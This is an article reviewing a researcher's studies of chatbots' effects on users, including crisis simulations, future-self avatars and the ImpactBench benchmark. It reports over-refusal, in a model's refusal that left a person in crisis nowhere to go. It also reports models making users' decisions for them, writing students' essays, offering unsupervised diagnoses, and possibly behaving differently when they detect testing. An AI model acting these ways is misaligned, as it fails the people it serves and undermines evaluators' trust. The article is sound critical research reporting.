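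OpenAI's models wrote the scenarios and the users' messages and scored the replies, and OpenAI's GPT-5 came first. The authors acknowledge that the judge may favor its own company's models, but think the poor results of the other three still point to real failures. The girl's conversation about her father supports their view, since readers don't need clinical training to see which reply was best. It is less clear how much of GPT-5's lead would remain if human clinicians scored the replies, and the authors recommend testing this.

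Differences between groups of users are less convincing. The odds of a helpful reply were 23.5% lower for elderly users than for other adults, and 29.4% higher for low-income users than for high-income ones. But GPT-5 wrote different stories for different groups, so the elderly users may have had harder problems. A fairer test would change only the user's age in each story.

The "real cases" came largely from news reports and lawsuits, and in some of them a family alleges that a chatbot contributed to a death. One of the anorexia cases describes Character.AI bots that posed as weight-loss coaches, and lists only potential harm to unnamed teenagers. Such cases are a reasonable source of situations to test, but they don't show how often chatbots cause these outcomes.

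Simulation is still useful for finding dangerous replies because the researchers could send the same messages to every model, thousands of times, without putting a vulnerable person at risk. The failure rates are harder to apply to real life because nobody knows how closely the scenarios match what people in crisis write. The researchers also tested the models without system prompts, which are the standing instructions a company adds to its product. Newer models have since surpassed all four that they tested.

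The authors mainly recommend that developers test whole conversations before releasing a model, instead of waiting for reports of harm. They want models to detect indirect signs of distress and to switch from sympathy to firm limits or emergency help when necessary. They don't regard refusal as a safe default, because a reply like Llama's leaves the person with nowhere to go for help.

The researchers go too far in claiming that models optimized for empathy do the most severe harm, because the experiment didn't vary empathy and the four models differ in many other ways. GPT-5's reply to the girl was also sympathetic, asking if she was hurt and telling her she didn't have to deal with this alone. The recommendations in both papers are joint, so they can't be attributed to Archiwaranguprok personally.

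### The Atlas of Human-AI Interaction

Archiwaranguprok also led a project to help people find and compare research on AI's effects. *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction* (Archiwaranguprok, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a website that maps individual findings, whereas most literature searches return whole papers. MIT Media Lab's *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction* also lists Hiroshi Ishii, the lab's associate director, on the team.

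For the first version, the team searched four databases for "human-AI interaction" and collected 1,888 abstracts. Claude Opus 4.1 extracted 2,037 findings from 1,124 of them; the rest were mostly theoretical papers, reviews and announcements. The model then rewrote each finding as a cause, a relationship and an effect, as in "AI explanations increase user trust." Software merged different names for the same thing, and the website showed causes and effects as points and findings as lines between them.

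Findings from separate papers can be connected when they share a concept. If one paper finds that explanations increase trust and another finds that trust increases use, a reader can trace a link from explanations to use. This is a good way to form a hypothesis, but the link may not hold because the two papers may have studied different people and systems.

The team also looked for concepts that link otherwise separate areas of research. LLMs ranked highest, and the team concluded that researchers in healthcare, education and accessibility study LLMs without learning much from each other. But the map doesn't include citations, so it can't show whether these researchers read one another's work.

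A much larger version followed in 2026, with 308,802 claims from 31,741 papers, each linked to its source. The source matters because counting claims alone can make the evidence look much stronger than it is. For example, 94 of 103 claims from uncontrolled observation reported that trust rose with transparency, compared with eight of 14 from controlled experiments. The other six experimental claims reported no effect.

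Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also describe how a policymaker might use the site to look up AI companions. The site has 139 claims about them from 29 papers, with 66 coded as harmful and 28 as beneficial. When the policymaker limits one set of results to adolescents, only one claim remains, from a study of 318 Reddit posts. The researchers use the example to show how little of the evidence may apply to the group a policy is meant to protect.

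They tested the first version with 20 researchers, without a separate comparison group, and reported that it was effective for finding research gaps. For the 2026 version, five people used the Atlas to write summaries of research and five used their usual tools. Two experts, who didn't know which tool each person had used, gave the Atlas summaries an average of 3.03 out of 5 and the others 2.87. With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the authors don't claim otherwise.

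In their comments, participants said they liked having findings in a standard form and had discovered papers they wouldn't have searched for, but one worried about "oversimplifying complex topics" and found the full map overwhelming. Another came across contradictory findings and couldn't tell whether researchers disagreed or the system had made a mistake. The authors list an expert check of the extracted claims as future work, so the site's error rate is still unknown.

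## Future selves, well-being and the ImpactBench evaluation, late 2025 to 2026

In two papers posted in December 2025, Archiwaranguprok and his colleagues had people talk to a chatbot and measured what changed, whereas the crisis simulations had no human participants.

### Conversations with a future self

Both papers use an AI-generated future self, or "digital twin", a character built from a person's details to speak as that person years from now. People who feel more connected to the person they will become, which psychologists call "future self-continuity", tend to make better financial decisions and have better health. Pataranutaporn and others built a text-only future self in 2024, without Archiwaranguprok.

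Albrecht, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Future You*, compared text, voice and video versions. Archiwaranguprok is one of three joint lead authors. The software builds the character in four steps:

1. The user answers open questions about their life so far, including proud moments and low points, and about the work, family and finances they hope to have in 30 years.
2. An image model ages a photo of the user by 30 years.
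3. Claude 4 turns the answers into "future memories". Someone who hopes to teach biology in Boston might get a memory of helping a struggling student pass.
4. Claude then draws on these memories to talk as the older person.

The researchers randomly assigned 92 US adults aged 18 to 40 to four groups of 23. One group typed to their future self. Another heard it speak in a clone of their own voice, and a third also saw the aged portrait move and talk. The control group talked to a chatbot with a neutral voice and face.

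After seven to ten minutes, all three versions had raised future self-continuity more than the control had, by 0.60 points for text, 0.74 for the avatar and 0.76 for voice. The differences among the three weren't significant. The authors conclude that developers can choose the cheapest format, but with only 23 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate difference. According to the abstract, the future selves also improved emotional well-being and motivation compared with the control. The paper's comparison between groups found no significant effect on either, although some scores rose within groups.

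In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) let people meet up to three simulated future selves. The 192 participants, aged 18 to 28, each named a decision they hadn't yet made, such as whether to apply to law school or medical school. The control group thought about the decision alone. Other groups met a future self who had taken the first option, one who had taken the second, or both. A final group met both and a third, whose path the software had suggested based on the participant's goals. For example, someone torn between medicine and engineering might meet a future self who was a professor of bioengineering.

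In the group that met three future selves, eight of 40 people (20.0%) ended up choosing the new path, while one of 37 people in the control group (2.7%) chose something other than their original options. Among those who met future selves from both of their original options, 34.2% switched, compared with 10.8% of the control group. Meeting only one future self seemed to pull people toward that self's option. Neither result reached the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.068 and 0.054), although the effect is described as significant in the abstract.

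The control group never received a third suggestion, so a written sentence proposing the new path might have worked as well as a talking avatar. The software also portrayed every path as turning out well, which could make a poor choice look attractive. The researchers recorded preferences immediately afterward and didn't track what people later did.

Monchai Lertsutthiwong and Kavin Winson, who co-authored both papers, list Kasikorn Labs as their affiliation and have email addresses at KBTG, a Thai technology company. Archiwaranguprok lists only MIT, and there is no evidence that he worked for KBTG. The first paper appeared at IUI 2026 and the second at the Augmented Humans conference the same year.

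### Predicting life satisfaction

Archiwaranguprok was the third of four authors on a study of whether LLMs can estimate how satisfied people are with their lives. It appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, according to the MIT Media Lab's list of his publications. If LLMs could do this well, governments could use them where surveys are too expensive.

In the study's preprint, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues used World Values Survey data on 1,000 people from each of 64 countries. They described each person to four LLMs, including the person's country, age, income, health and sense of freedom, and asked each model to estimate the person's life satisfaction from 0 to 10. They then compared the estimates with people's own survey answers.

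The LLMs were wrong by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, and an ordinary linear regression by 1.37. The regression had an advantage because the researchers fitted it to 80% of the survey before testing it on the rest, while the LLMs saw no survey answers. But fitting a regression requires survey answers, so an LLM's estimate would be most useful in countries without a survey. The LLMs' errors, however, tended to be larger in poorer countries with less internet access.

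The models also underestimated the differences between countries. After adjusting for people's circumstances, actual life satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the US level to 1.0 above it, while the models' estimates mostly stayed within half a point of the US level. The models gave too little weight to income and freedom and too much to unemployment and poor health. Three of the four also gave too much weight to education.

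To find out why, the researchers gave the models fabricated studies in which, for example, listening to unicorn voices made people more satisfied and having a dinosaur companion made them less so. Three models then adjusted their estimates for things in between, such as befriending creatures that speak riddles, according to how similar the wording was. The researchers take this as evidence that LLMs rely on surface similarity instead of understanding, but it is weak evidence, because a person who knew nothing else about unicorns might make the same guess.

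In a separate test, they told Claude that life satisfaction is typically lower in sub-Saharan Africa. This reduced its errors there without eliminating them and changed its estimates for countries in other regions.

### How ImpactBench works

ImpactBench, released in October 2026, scores how AI models treat the people who use them. Archiwaranguprok is the first of 20 authors. The project began at MIT Media Lab's *Workshop for Designing Benchmarks for Human Flourishing with AI* in October 2025, which brought together 80 experts from more than 40 institutions.

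Unlike the scripted users in the crisis simulations, ImpactBench's simulated users respond to the model's replies. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, illustrate the process with a learner who can't decide between a design course and a programming course:

1. Experts proposed behaviors to test, with evidence that they matter, and the team took others from existing benchmarks. Claude Opus 5 drafted these as metrics, each describing one observable behavior, and researchers reviewed the drafts. Here the behavior is inviting the learner to weigh the courses against their own interests and priorities.
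2. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote three situations for each metric and adapted each to a teenager and an adult. The teenager might be at secondary school and the adult in continuing education, but both want the model to choose for them.
3. Claude Sonnet 5 played the learner for up to six turns with each tested model. It had a hidden goal of making the model fail and instructions for certain turns. At turn three, for example, the learner might stress that enrollment closes soon.
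4. GPT-5.6 Luna, the LLM judge, read the conversation and decided whether the behavior had occurred. A model that merely compared the courses itself wouldn't count, because it hadn't asked the learner to think.
5. Software turned the verdict into a pass or fail. Inviting the learner to think is desirable, so a model passes if it does so. For a harmful behavior, a model passes if it avoids it.

ImpactBench has 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks, 460 for desirable behaviors and 349 for harmful ones. Each metric produced 60 conversations, one for each combination of three situations, two ages and ten models, for a total of 48,540.

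Models showed the desirable behavior in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the harmful one in 53.1%. Part of this gap may come from the scoring. In one conversation, a simulated user asked GPT-5.6 Terra whether to leave a stable job for a more promising one in a place with higher housing costs. Terra first offered a way to compare the two. When the user grew frustrated and demanded an answer, it replied, "Turn down this offer." It later said it had been too certain and returned to the trade-offs.

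The researchers treat this as a failure because Terra made the decision for the user. The same conversation might well pass a metric for helping the user think. If one good moment can earn a pass and one lapse can cause a fail, several turns of pressure will tend to widen the gap. The judge's rules for conflicting turns may limit this effect. The researchers also point out that the two kinds of metric test different behaviors, so the gap doesn't prove that avoiding harm is harder.

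### Whether experts agree with the judge

Nineteen outside experts reviewed conversations for 18 of the metrics. The judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of cases, which the paper also reports as a Cohen's kappa of 0.667. Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

With two possible verdicts, chance agreement is one half whenever either the judge or the experts answer "yes" half the time. Kappa is then (0.833 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.667, or two-thirds of the possible improvement over chance. The adjustment matters because chance agreement can be much higher. If the judge and the experts each said "yes" 90% of the time, they would agree in 82% of cases by chance, and the same 83.3% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.07.

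The 83.3% agreement rate probably rests on only 36 conversations, because a majority requires several reviewers and only 36 conversations had more than one. If the judge matched the experts on 30 of those 36, its true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 92%. The 36 conversations came from an earlier set of models and covered four metrics from one benchmark, all apparently for desirable behaviors, so they provide little evidence about whether the judge recognizes harmful behavior correctly.

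The team's internal experts checked another sample of 87 verdicts. They agreed with 70, disagreed with six and were unsure about the rest. This is reassuring, although the experts were assessing verdicts the judge had already given, which may have influenced them.

The outside experts often disagreed. Pairs of experts gave the same rating only 44% of the time on whether a model had supported a learner step by step, and 73% of the time on whether it had corrected a user's false sense of intimacy with the AI. The experts considered the example conversations an adequate test of the metric in 20 of 33 assessments.

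### Results by model and age

The table gives two figures for each kind of behavior. One counts every conversation equally, and the other counts every benchmark equally, so benchmarks with many metrics don't dominate.

| Model | Desirable behavior shown | Desirable, equal benchmarks | Harm avoided | Harm avoided, equal benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 75.1% | 72.4% | 68.4% | 63.3% |
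| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 72.3% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.0% | 71.5% | 63.6% | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.5% | 69.6% | 59.8% | 55.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.5% | 66.9% | 64.3% | 58.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68.5% | 66.4% | 49.9% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 67.8% | 64.3% | 50.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.4% | 61.2% | 38.7% | 32.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.7% | 60.8% | 39.5% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.2% | 57.4% | 29.8% | 25.8% |

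The models differ much more in avoiding harm than in being helpful. Their broad order is the same under both methods, but close rankings can change, and Luna drops from second to fourth at avoiding harm when each benchmark counts equally. The researchers also recalculated the results 10,000 times with different random selections of metrics. Terra's 2.1-point lead over Luna on avoiding harm was distinguishable from zero, but its lead on desirable behavior was not. These tests covered the choice of metrics, but the researchers ran each conversation only once, so the margins don't include variation between runs.

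OpenAI's models took the top two places, but one of them was also the judge, so it scored its own conversations. The crisis simulations had the same problem. When Luna judged 240 conversations three times each, it gave the same verdict every time for 82.5% of them, but a consistent judge can still be biased toward its own company's models. Repeating the scoring with another company's model would help show whether this happened.

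MIT Media Lab calls ImpactBench independent because researchers evaluate the models instead of the companies that build them. But Google's charitable arm, Google.org, supported the project, according to MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. Google's two models ranked sixth and eighth for desirable behavior, so the rankings show no obvious sign of favoritism.

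Models did worst in learning, where they showed desirable behavior in 45.9% of evaluations and avoided harm in 16.3%. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, first asked a student for ideas and later wrote the whole essay, though it refused to invent citations. The exact figures for learning are uncertain because the experts disagreed about what counts as supporting a learner. In physical health, models often gave useful information but avoided harm in only 34.9% of evaluations, mostly because they offered diagnoses or recommended medication without a clinician.

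On a benchmark about AI intruding on people's planning, all ten models failed every harm metric, with 420 failures in 420 conversations. This looks like a fault in the test, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to audit the scoring before attributing the failures to the models.

Age made little difference overall. Models avoided harm slightly more often with teenagers, by 2.7 points, and did about equally well on desirable behavior. The paper emphasizes some exceptions. Models were 26.7 points less likely to give teenagers small steps to try for themselves, and 20 points less likely to offer emotional support without encouraging dependence. But each metric has only 30 conversations per age group, so these differences amount to eight and six conversations. Across hundreds of metrics, a few gaps this large could arise by chance. They justify more testing with teenage users, but are weak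 evidence that models generally treat teenagers worse.

The public website turns the scores into an "AI Nutrition Label" with letter grades. The grades are easier for a parent to read than a table, but they can exaggerate small differences. Luna gets a B− overall for a score of 0.71, while Claude Sonnet 5 gets a C+ for 0.69. An overall grade is also hard to reconcile with the paper's argument that no single score can describe a model's effect on people.

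### Whether the scores predict effects on people

The ImpactBench paper acknowledges that no one has yet shown that people fare better with a high-scoring model than with a low-scoring one. For example, a model can pass a metric for supporting a user's agency without the user becoming more independent.

The link is more plausible for some metrics than others. The authors cite research suggesting that unguided use of AI can reduce learning, while systems that prompt people to reason for themselves can improve their judgment. A model that writes a student's essay therefore probably harms the student's learning. The case against pet names, which ImpactBench counts as harmful, is less clear. Some outside reviewers questioned whether feeling close to an AI is always harmful, and many posts in the Reddit study described a net benefit from an AI relationship.

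The failure rates are also a poor guide to ordinary use. Internal reviewers judged that the simulated user put significant or extreme pressure on the model in 71% of sampled conversations. Someone who accepts the first answer may never see the behavior this pressure brings out, while someone who talks to a chatbot every day for a year may see more of it. Six turns are also too few for dependence or loss of skill to develop. Models may behave differently if they recognize that they are being tested, and the researchers tried to prevent such recognition but couldn't rule it out.

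The researchers tested models through the interfaces that companies offer to programmers. The results may not apply to consumer products, which add their own instructions, memory and safeguards, and in some cases special modes for learning or for children.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues describe connecting the scores to real outcomes as "the essential next step". A direct test would randomly assign people to a high-scoring or low-scoring model for several weeks, then measure what they had learned or how they felt. The future-self experiments also randomized real users, but each conversation lasted only minutes.

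### Other 2026 papers and current position

Archiwaranguprok was second author of *Anthology*, a short paper at CHI 2026 about an AI interface for making sense of conversations and reducing radicalization in them. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), by Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, applies the psychology of grief to the end of a relationship with an AI companion. One of its designs is a cloud-shaped companion whose limited lifespan is clear from the start. RankDBLP also lists him as third of six authors on a 2026 preprint led by Cathy Mengying Fang, but the preprint's title is unconfirmed.

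In early December 2026, the ImpactBench website listed him first on its team, at the MIT Media Lab. His lab profile from July 2026 described him as a graduate student. No source gives an expected graduation date or a later position.
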